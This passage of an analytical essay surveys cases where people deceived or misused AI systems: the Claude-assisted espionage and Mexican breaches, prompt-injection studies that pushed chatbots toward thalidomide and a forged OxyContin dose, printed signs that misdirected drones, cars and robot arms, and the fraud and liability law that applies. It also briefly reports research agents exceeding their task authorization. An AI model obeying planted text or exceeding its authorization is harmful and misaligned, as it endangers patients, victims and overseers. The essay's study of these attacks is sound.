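A similar case became public three months later. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found that an unknown person had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter records. Gambit didn't make the model and worked from recovered forensic material, so its findings are some outside evidence that criminals can use Claude this way. But Gambit is a young security company that benefits from attention.

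The details changed as the investigation went on. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted 10 agencies and a financial institution as victims. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit's full report in April counted nine government organizations and dated the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, longer than the earlier estimate of about a month. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the remote commands and that the attack exposed more than 195 million taxpayer records. It attributes much of the damage to outdated security at the agencies.

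It is less clear that the attacker deceived Claude. ThreatCluster's short summary says the attacker posed as part of a bug bounty program. That would be the same kind of lie the spies told, since a bounty program gives people permission to look for security holes. Claims Journal describes prompts that told the chatbot to act as an elite hacker, which doesn't hide that the work is hacking. If Claude complied because of the role, its safeguards failed without anyone deceiving it. The attacker may well have used both approaches, and it would take the full conversations to tell which one mattered.

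There are probably many more cases of misuse than these two. Malpedia's catalogue entry for Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), also lists the company's September 2026 report on misuse and tags it with 37 GTG labels. The labels don't indicate how many of those users had to lie to the AI.

### Manipulation or misuse

Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, an American law firm's memo on the espionage campaign, says that the hackers "tricked" Claude. On Anthropic's account, this is correct in the functional sense, because the hackers "had to convince" the model before it would take part. The harm fell on third parties, which the definition of manipulation allows for. If the group had set up a fake security firm and hired an honest human tester to break into the same companies,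 we would say that it had deceived the tester, and most people would consider the tester a victim of sorts.

The argument for calling it misuse is that the agents worked for the hackers and did what the hackers wanted. The hackers set the agents up, gave them their tools and decided what they could do, so the hackers were the deployer as well as the user. In the Grok theft, by contrast, the attacker turned Bankr's agent against a wallet holder it was supposed to serve.

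Unlike Bankr's agent, a confused deputy that already had access to the money, Claude had no access to the 30 targets when the campaign began. It got in through security holes and stolen passwords, as a human hacker would have. The lie gave the hackers cheap skilled labor, which they could have sought from another company's model or from one without safeguards. The lie is therefore a better explanation for Claude's participation than for the break-ins.

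Misuse is the better main label for this last reason. But the description should also mention the deception, since the campaign meets all five conditions for a documented case. The agents worked on real systems and issued the harmful commands themselves. By Anthropic's account, a human's lie was a cause. The intruders took data from at least one technology company, and the report is a primary source, though one-sided. So people did trick an AI system into causing serious harm, without turning it against anyone it served. The Mexican breach meets the other conditions about as well, but it's doubtful whether it meets the one on false content, and Gambit's findings are the main evidence for all of them.

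### Blame, counting and remedies

The hackers are to blame whether we call this misuse or manipulation. The choice matters more for how we judge the company that made the model. In its report, Anthropic calls the subject misuse but also says several times that the group "manipulated" Claude, which makes the model sound like one of the victims.

A developer deserves that sympathy only to the extent that the lie was hard to detect. Security testers do break into systems and steal passwords with their clients' permission, and Claude could not tell from the conversation whether permission existed. That is a reasonable excuse for the early steps. The excuse is weaker once Claude was sorting a company's private data by its value as intelligence, because a tester has little reason to want that.

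Labels also affect the statistics. Lying is an obvious way to get past a refusal, so a count of "tricked" AI systems that included every lie by a user could take in a large share of AI-assisted crime. A hacker doesn't need to lie to a model that has no safeguards, so the same break-in would count as a trick only if the model had them. A company that made its model stricter could therefore see its number of "deceptions" go up.

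OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) avoids this by describing the chatbot as "being used by a hacker", though the entry also includes the detail that the hackers got around its guardrails. Entries would be more informative if they recorded separately who was directing the system and whether anyone lied to it.

This difference greatly affects which remedies can work, because a criminal who deploys the AI also chooses its tools and rules. Nobody can count on a spending limit or a similar check in that case, so protection has to come from the company that provides the model and the organizations under attack.

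Claude misjudged the requests at first. Anthropic eventually discovered the campaign from the sustained pattern of activity across the group's accounts, which no single request would have revealed. It then banned the accounts over ten days and improved its detection of hacking. A provider could also require proof of identity from customers who want help with intrusive testing. That would make the spies' lie harder to tell, but it wouldn't affect criminals who run a model on private machines. The targets' own defenses, such as repairing known flaws, work the same way whether or not the attacker had to lie to an AI.

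### Payment fraud in India

In autumn 2026, criminals used AI to steal money from Indian banks, lenders and payment companies in a campaign that CERT-In, the country's computer security agency, calls Crafty Falcon. Prokerala's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers used publicly available AI tools made for breaking into computer systems. The tools wrote attack scripts, adapted malware to the target's responses and did much of the work with little human help. The attackers often struck on weekends and holidays. They tried small payments before large ones and returned to firms that hadn't fully repaired their systems.

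Criminals were using AI agents to get into financial systems, send money out through payment interfaces and erase the evidence, according to a joint advisory from the Indian Home Ministry's cybercrime center and CERT-In (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). In individual cases, the unauthorized payments came to tens of millions of rupees.

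CERT-In hasn't published a total. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, puts small lenders' losses above 300 crore rupees, roughly $30 million. Jagran's Hindi report *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां* counts 12 companies around Delhi that lost more than 65 crore rupees in three months. Both are press figures, but they suggest much larger losses than those from any known theft from a deceived agent.

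A later warning, published on 20 November in CERT-In's *Advisories*, has caused some confusion about what AI did. It reports two findings. The first is that criminals changed business records, or records of who may approve a payment, at companies outside the financial sector. The companies' ordinary payment systems then paid the wrong people. The second, which CERT-In says came from "separate threat-hunting activities", is that attackers in several sectors were using AI-driven tools to break in. CERT-In doesn't say in the notice that these tools caused the payments.

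The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) combines the two findings. The headline is fair for banks and fintech firms, because the earlier advisory connects AI agents to the payments. But the article goes too far when it extends the claim to the companies in the November notice, which are technology suppliers and platforms that pay vendors. It also includes a useful quote from another notice, in which CERT-In found that AI tools had cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours.

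None of these warnings reports that anyone deceived an AI system. Attackers don't need to lie to a tool built for attacking computers. If such a tool passed its work to a general-purpose model that would refuse an honest request, somebody may have lied to that model, but neither agency mentions it. At the companies outside finance, the payment systems did act on false records. That fits the functional definition of deception, but as far as CERT-In describes them, those systems were ordinary business software. On present evidence, the Indian attackers misused AI without lying to it, so the attacks would fail the condition on false content even though the losses were real.

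The Hacker News article also mentions AI agents under research and evaluation that, in CERT-In's words, "exceeded their task authorization" and got into Indian systems. If nobody tricked them or told them to do it, these failures involved no attacker. A reader who skims the article could easily mistake all of this for one wave of AI attacks.

### The $129 million impersonation case

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a fraud that allegedly took about $129 million from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), calls the voice-copying software in the alleged scheme "super intelligence". The indictment calls it artificial intelligence, according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three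 Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the press release names no AI tool. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain. The United States is seeking their extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

Brinsa, a consultant, summarizes the alleged method. The group posed as the chief executive and emailed an employee who could approve large payments. The email described a secret deal. The group then tried to arrange a call, in which it used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer, played by an accomplice using the name of a real attorney at a real firm. The accomplice eventually explained where to send the money. Prosecutors say one of the men kept a handwritten script for these calls, which included an answer in case the employee asked who else knew about the deal.

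If this is accurate, the AI produced the voices and faces its users asked for, and the users deceived the people who heard them rather than the AI. The users might have had to lie to a voice-copying service about having the executive's consent, but Brinsa's account of the indictment mentions no such lie. Employees, not the AI, sent the money, so the case fails the condition on the system's own action as well as the one on false content. It would still dominate any total that mixed the categories, since $129 million is more than 600 times the highest estimate for the Grok theft.

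The remedies would be different too. The group sought about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank, where an employee believed the callers and authorized a payment. The bank's back office stopped the wire, for reasons not given in the indictment. A month later a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. Brinsa advises hanging up, calling the executive on a number the company already has, and having someone who wasn't on the call confirm the receiving account. Making AI models better at spotting lies would not have helped either bank, because neither had left the decision to an AI.

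## Medical and physical harm: what has been shown only in tests

Nobody was physically hurt in the thefts and break-ins described so far. But AI systems now give medical advice, renew prescriptions and steer robots, so an attacker who deceives one could injure someone. Researchers have tested this with invented patients, photographs and small robots. Neither their studies nor the related official notices and press coverage describe a patient or bystander injured in such an attack. It may still have happened, since such an injury could easily go unrecognized.

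People have come to harm after following a chatbot's advice, but that is a different problem from someone tricking the chatbot. *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, a report by the security company Mindgard, cites the example of a Californian teenager who died after asking ChatGPT how to combine drugs. Nothing in its brief account suggests that anyone had tampered with the chatbot.

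### Planted advice in medical chats

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether planted text could make chatbots recommend dangerous treatments. The researchers wrote 12 conversations between an invented patient and a chatbot. Partway through each one, a program added hidden text to the patient's message. Some of this text promoted a product as suitable for the patient's complaint, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers ran every conversation three times on each of three small, cheap models, both with and without the hidden text.

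The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with the hidden text and in 4 of 108 without it. This difference of about 91 percentage points is much clearer evidence of cause than any of the real incidents provide. In 75 of the conversations, the models still gave the bad advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

The team then tried the most alarming scenario, in which a pregnant woman asks about nausea and the hidden text promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, on three leading models of October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None of them recommended it without the hidden text. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the stronger models could be tricked too.

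The attack assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, could change messages before they reached the model. An attacker with that much control could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen without deceiving the model. The finding matters more for text hidden in web pages or medical records, which Lee and colleagues warn about but didn't test.

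The tests used general-purpose models, not a medical service with real patients, and no clinician took part in the conversations. In practice, a patient would need a doctor to prescribe thalidomide or the opioid oxycodone and a pharmacist to dispense it. Red ginseng, which the hidden text promoted in five of the scenarios, usually requires neither. The models recommended it every time, including to patients with bleeding or in cancer treatment, for whom the clinicians on the research team rated the potential harm as high. Injury would therefore be more likely to come from an ordinary product like this, or from a delay in getting proper care, than from the most dangerous drugs.

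The AI Incident Database contains a news article about this study, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The study was an experiment without patients, so counting every medical entry in the database as an injury would overstate the number of people harmed.

### The prescription chatbot in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by the startup Doctronic. It confirms who they are, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy. The state waived some of its rules to allow this for about 190 common drugs.

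Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot that same month. Its researchers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then gave it forged official notices about changes in medical guidance. The chatbot accepted a tripled standard dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin and wrote it into the summary that a doctor receives before a video appointment. The summary, including the false dose, also carried over into later chats.

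Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) first describes this as a trick on the system behind Utah's program, but later says that Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Doctronic's reply centers on that difference. Its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (*The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, 2026) that the Utah version takes drugs from the patient's records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It also excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Pavelle said a researcher might get the chatbot to state a different dose, but that wouldn't change the code that handles renewals. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, answered that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

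If Pavelle's description is accurate, the Utah system has the kind of fixed check that Meta's account recovery lacked, and the tripled dose could not have got through. The state supports this description, but no outside test of the Utah version seems to be public. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* concludes only that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", whereas a security test examines what happens when someone deliberately tries to trick the system.

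A patient could get past all of those checks with a much simpler lie, by hiding a new symptom to get a renewal. A database can confirm the drug and the dose, but not whether the patient has left out a symptom. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The patient who lied would be the one harmed, and could probably deceive a human doctor in the same way. Mindgard suggests a worse possibility, in which one person tampers with a chat and someone else in the household relies on it.

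After about seven months, the Utah program was still in its first phase, with Doctronic's own physicians reviewing the AI's decisions before prescriptions went to the pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them.

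This protection is weaker if the doctor relies on what the chatbot wrote. Mindgard's forged dose would have reached the doctor as the AI's recommendation, with no sign that the patient had supplied it. Most doctors would probably question a tripled opioid dose, but a smaller change might go unnoticed. Mindgard didn't test this, because it requested no prescriptions and avoided real consultations.

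The doctors will also review fewer cases. Medical Economics (2026) reports that they have to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can act alone in that class. In the second phase, Doctronic will check only 10 percent of cases. If it picks them at random, about nine in ten renewals obtained with a lie would go to the pharmacy without a doctor's review. Utah is adding similar programs. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) counted four companies by October.

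### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Some experimental robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, to decide what to do next. Such a model can read a sign in front of the camera and may treat the words as an instruction, in which case an attacker could give the robot instructions using only a printed sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find the wording, colors and placement of signs that most often changed a model's decision. They tried the signs on research software for landing drones, driving cars and tracking vehicles from the air. On pictures the search hadn't used, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the choice the attacker wanted in 71 percent of the landing tests, 82 percent of the driving tests and 91 percent of the tracking tests. Without a sign, it made that choice at most 2 percent of the time. A smaller open model,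 InternVL, made the attacker's choice in 51 to 67 percent of tests, but it was wrong in 15 to 33 percent even without a sign.

The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator with two rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one. It then chose the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs.

For a physical test, the researchers put printed signs in front of a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another small robot, the only thing at risk in the test. The right decision was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to go in about 4 percent of cases without a sign, 88 percent with a sign on the other robot and 92.5 percent with a sign beside it. In one explanation, the model identified the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The researchers seem to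 have scored the model's commands on photographs from the car, so these percentages measure bad decisions, not crashes.

On a real road, other equipment could keep such a decision from harming a pedestrian. A brake triggered by a distance sensor would stop the car regardless of what the model had read, and *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes systems that keep a robot from hitting objects or check its plans against fixed rules. Burbano and colleagues don't report testing their signs against a car with a separate brake. Such a brake would do little for the drone, because landing on the wrong roof breaks no speed limit and may not register as a collision until someone is underneath.

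Robots can't safely ignore all signs either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) includes two edited street scenes in which a driving model turned because of a roadside advertisement, then drove past a genuine road-closure notice. A car that ignored all text would not be misled by the advertisement, but it would also miss the closure notice.

### Notes on a robot's workbench

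Newer work on robot arms found lower rates and helps explain why the attacks succeed. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three colored baskets, and put a printed note beside the baskets. They then asked three models to plan the next move from the photographs. GPT-4o followed the attacker's note in 27.0 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 percent. A note with a friendly greeting never had this effect.

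Notes that looked like ordinary labels always failed. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked best, succeeding on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the command. When the researchers spelled out the whole sorting rule in the command to the robot, the notes' overall success rate on Gemini rose from 21 to 41 percent, apparently because a note could then look like a change to the rule.

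The models mentioned the note in their explanations in 99.9 percent of the successful attacks. The success rate therefore splits neatly into two parts:

$$P(\text{obeys}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{mentions note})$$

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27 percent, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or 5 percent. Qwen mentioned the note somewhat less often, but the larger difference is that it usually refused to follow the note after mentioning it.

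The study didn't move a robot arm, and the worst outcome if it had would have been a plastic banana in the wrong basket. Samarakoon and colleagues imagine a note that makes an arm swing out near a person, but they didn't test one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results here and on the driving tests are weak evidence about current models.

Some robot demonstrations involved misuse instead. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which researchers used the robot's own language interface, as a malicious user would, to make robots block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people. According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), such an attack requires the model to agree and then to produce commands that the machine can carry out. Early attempts often failed at the second step.

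### Few opportunities or unrecognized injuries

If attackers have injured few or no people this way, the simplest explanation is that few AI systems can yet physically affect someone without another person's involvement. Bankr's agent could send money in one step, while Doctronic's needed a doctor and a pharmacist before it could affect a patient. A spokesperson for the US Food and Drug Administration told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. Attackers also usually earn nothing from injuring a stranger, whereas they can sell stolen tokens.

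This reasoning doesn't apply to medical advice. People at home ask chatbots about their health and act on the answers, and the only person who can check an answer is the patient, who asked because they didn't know. If an attacker changed the advice to recommend a remedy sold in shops, the patient could buy it without seeing a doctor.

Such injuries would be hard to recognize, because the patient is often already ill and hidden text leaves nothing suspicious on the screen. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the patient's regular doctor isn't alerted to an AI renewal, although the renewal goes into a database that the doctor's records system may be able to read. After about three months, Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because the office was relying on Doctronic and the public to notice them, and a practitioner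 still had to authorize every renewal then.

Robots have a similar problem with evidence. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use these models and found that the robots often lack complete records of what they perceived and did, so investigators may be unable to tell which component caused an accident. A crash would be visible, but an attacker could remove the sign before anyone looked for it.

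Lawsuits could reveal hidden cases, but few seem to be coming. Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said that courts haven't worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm, mostly because nobody has asked them to. The lack of lawsuits fits either explanation, since patients don't sue over a cause they never discover.

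For prescriptions and robots, the lack of known real-world cases is probably due mainly to a shortage of opportunities. Prescribing leaves records, and robots run by these models are still mostly in laboratories. Unrecognized cases are more plausible for medical advice, because the opportunity already exists and almost nobody is in a position to notice. Once Doctronic's doctors stop reviewing every renewal, harmful prescriptions will also become easier to obtain and harder to notice.

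## Whether tricking a machine is fraud, and who bears the loss

Nearly everything that people are known to have taken by deceiving AI systems is money, data or accounts. Taking them this way may not legally count as fraud, because fraud has traditionally meant deceiving a person. When a bakery's AI agent pays a thief because of text hidden in an invoice, perhaps nobody has read the text or believed anything false. Two American prosecutions over automated software, neither of which involved AI, have tested how well fraud law applies when a machine is tricked. Both have so far ended in acquittals, but for reasons that would help a thief who lies to an AI agent less than it might seem.

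### The Mango Markets loan

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange run by a program that lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of the exchange's token, MNGO. He held contracts whose value followed that price, so the program calculated that he had enough collateral and let him withdraw about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said he never intended to repay it.

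In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation, in what the Justice Department called its first case about open-market manipulation of cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the commodities fraud and market manipulation convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved that he made a false statement.

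Prosecutors had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg falsely promised to repay. In passages quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge replied that the platform had no terms of service and required no such promise. The button could equally have been labeled "access collateral". Prosecutors also argued that pressing it implied that the collateral was valuable. But "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral," the judge wrote, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

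Eisenberg had pushed up the price himself, but MNGO really did trade at that price for a short time, and the program read it correctly. Similarly, someone who holds a lighted match under a thermostat really does make it hot, and hasn't lied about the temperature. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether a program can be deceived. If Eisenberg had typed a false figure into a loan form, it would have counted against him.

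WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes the ruling as one of three recent decisions that went badly for prosecutors. A trader who manipulates a market only by trading tells no obvious lie, so prosecutors have often tried to present the trading itself as an implied false statement.

The government appealed, and filed its arguments on 22 December 2025. It says the judge ignored the platform's user guide, which told borrowers that they had to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they repaid. It also compares the program to the software banks use to approve loans, and points out that people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after the withdrawals. The comparison with banks is a good argument that software can be defrauded, but it doesn't show that there was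 a false statement. The user guide might, because it bears on what pressing "borrow" meant. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

### Bait for trading bots

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers and MIT graduates, set a trap for trading bots on Ethereum in April 2023. They targeted "sandwich" bots, which look for someone else's pending purchase, buy the same token first, and sell it once that purchase has raised the price. The brothers placed eight purchases as bait, and the bots arranged their own trades around those purchases.

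The brothers needed to see the bots' trades before they became final. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, and computers called validators add the blocks to the public record. Many validators get their blocks through a relay, a go-between that is supposed to keep the contents secret until the validator has signed a summary of the block. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents. The brothers then replaced their bait purchases with sales, which left the bots holding tokens that were hard to sell. In one example from the trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. Prosecutors put the total at $25 million, taken in about 12 seconds.

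A jury couldn't agree on a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and two conspiracy charges, finding no evidence of a material false statement. The zeros in the summary, she wrote, "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient." Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Neder v. United States* (1999), prosecutors don't have to prove that a victim relied on a lie, but the lie must be capable of influencing the decision. The zeros couldn't have influenced the software's decision because it never read the field that contained them.

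This comes close to the functional test of deception. The relay would have handed over the block with correct fields too, so it wasn't deceived in that sense either. The bots were more plausibly deceived, since the bait did change what they did. At an earlier hearing, reported in DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors called switching the bait from purchases to sales a deception. Defense lawyer Patrick Looby answered that the bait included no promise about the order of transactions in the block. Clarke sided with the defense. She found no misrepresentation in the trades and noted that no market rules prohibited them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

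The bots' owners had programmed them on the assumption that a visible purchase would go through. The brothers exploited that assumption without stating that it was true, much as a poker player exploits an opponent's guess about a large bet. Clarke added that she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law.

The Peraire-Bueno brothers' acquittal is final because their jury never reached a verdict, and American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal if winning would mean a second trial. Eisenberg's acquittal could still be overturned, because his jury convicted him of wire fraud and an appeals court could restore that conviction without a new trial.

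### Fraud without a deceived mind

English courts dealt with tricked machines long before computers. In *R v Hands* (1887), some men used metal discs instead of pennies to get cigarettes out of a vending machine. The court treated this as larceny, the old name for theft, which didn't require anyone to be deceived. Theft suits cases where someone carries goods away, but it fits less well when a machine provides a service or grants credit, and in those cases prosecutors had to prove deception. In a 1903 case about the London and Globe Finance Corporation, Mr Justice Buckley had defined deceiving as getting a man to believe something false. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in a 2002 report that a machine can't be deceived because it has no mind.

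Parliament's solution was the Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person commits fraud under section 2 by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to gain by it or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), a representation can count as made when someone submits it, "or anything implying it", to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without a human involved. The offense is complete once the person makes the representation, even if nobody believes it or loses anything, so a court doesn't have to decide what a machine believes.

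German legislators took a different approach, adding a separate offense of computer fraud to the Criminal Code in 1986. Ordinary fraud under section 263 requires a person to form a mistaken belief. Computer fraud under section 263a instead requires the offender to influence the result of data processing through an incorrect program, false or incomplete data, unauthorized use of data, or some other unauthorized interference. Unlike the English offense, it requires someone to suffer a financial loss, although an attempt is also a crime.

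The German wording can therefore cover people who never state anything false. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to a man who emptied gambling machines using illegally obtained knowledge of their program. But German courts limit what counts as "unauthorized". In a 2001 case about cash machines, the same court asked whether the conduct would have deceived an imaginary bank clerk who checked only what the machine checked.

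### When the machine is an AI agent

The bakery customer who falsely says that a cake never arrived is easy to convict under either statute. The customer made a false representation to a system designed to respond to messages, and used false data to change its decision at the bakery's expense. American law should reach the same result. The relay ignored the false fields, but a language model reads the complaint and may pay because of it, so the lie is material. In this respect, fraud is easier to prove against someone who deceives an AI agent than against someone who exploits ordinary code.

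Hidden instructions are harder to prosecute as fraud. "Send the money to this account" is a command, and a command is neither true nor false. Under section 2(5), a representation can be made to a machine, but it must still be false, so English prosecutors would have to find a false representation that the command implies. The obvious one is that the text comes from somebody entitled to give the order. This should be enough for a doctored invoice, which also falsely claims that money is due. It is less certain for a bare command on a web page, where a defendant could say that nothing on the page suggested it came from anyone in particular. Prosecutors could then use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers.

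Germany's phrase about other unauthorized interference fits a bare command better, but the comparison with an imaginary clerk is still a problem. The better comparison is with a clerk who, like the model, can't tell a web page's text from the employer's instructions, and who would therefore think an order in the small print to pay a stranger was genuine. An ordinary clerk would ignore that order, so comparing the model with one might suggest that no equivalent of fraud took place.

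In the Grok and Bankr theft, the order that reached Bankr's agent under Grok's name falsely implied that the wallet's holder wanted to pay, and the agent acted on it. An English or German court would probably find fraud if it had jurisdiction. In the United States, the defense would cite Mango Markets and argue that the agent obeyed posts from the account, exactly as Bankr had designed it to. That is a serious argument, but in that case Eisenberg put up collateral whose market price was briefly real, while the thief here had no consent from the wallet's holder.

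Freysa's winner would be safe under all of these laws, despite lying to the agent about its tools, because the organizers had invited players to try.

### The company that deploys the agent

Convicting a thief doesn't return the money, and thieves are often impossible to find. The loss then usually falls on the company that deployed the agent, if the money was its own. If the agent harmed a customer, the company may try to blame the software.

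In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website chatbot, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. That was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. Air Canada had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars,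 including interest and fees.

The decision is cited far more often than most small-claims rulings, but other courts don't have to follow it. It also didn't involve an attacker. Moffatt asked an honest question and relied on the answer, so the decision doesn't entitle people to keep what they get by lying to a chatbot. A company could demand that money back if it could find the person who took it. The ruling is more useful to an innocent outsider, such as an account owner who is locked out because an impostor tricked a company's support agent. The company can't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent, though the owner would still have to show that the company had been careless or had broken a contract.

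California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, writes a similar idea into law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took proper care or that somebody else was at fault, so a company whose agent was tricked by an unusually clever attack might win.

### The customer or the bank

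Now suppose a bank customer has her own AI agent pay her household bills, and text hidden in one bill tricks it into paying a stranger. The bank's duty to refund her depends on whether she authorized the payment, but payment law developed around people who either made a payment themselves or didn't.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 in most cases, if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or code quickly. A transfer is unauthorized if another person initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person a card or password, the protection doesn't apply until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

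The bank would argue either that an AI agent isn't a person, so the woman made the payment herself with a faulty tool, or that the exception applies because she gave her password to the company that runs the agent. She would answer that the stranger initiated the payment by taking control of her agent, and that she had given the stranger nothing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2021 guidance supports her by analogy. The bureau treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief tricks a person into revealing a password and then uses it to make the transfer.

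Her argument seems the better one when a stranger's text chose both the payee and the amount. It is much weaker if the agent, while shopping for her, bought something worthless from a fraudulent site, like the $3 license that some models paid for in Zscaler's tests. A person who makes that purchase herself has authorized it, and it is hard to see why using an agent should improve her position.

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Under the commercial code that American states have adopted, a bank can generally leave a business with the loss if the two had agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. An agent that logs in with the bakery's own credentials would normally pass any such procedure. Regulation E wouldn't have been much help with Grok's wallet either, because it isn't clear that the rules cover cryptocurrency. The bureau proposed in January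 2025 to apply them to some digital wallets but withdrew the proposal that May.

British customers have two kinds of protection, but a payment made by a tricked agent might not qualify for either. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment promptly, and the customer usually bears no more than £35 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. But a payment counts as authorized if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If a customer has agreed that the agent's login counts as consent, the bank can say that the agent's payment to a thief was authorized.

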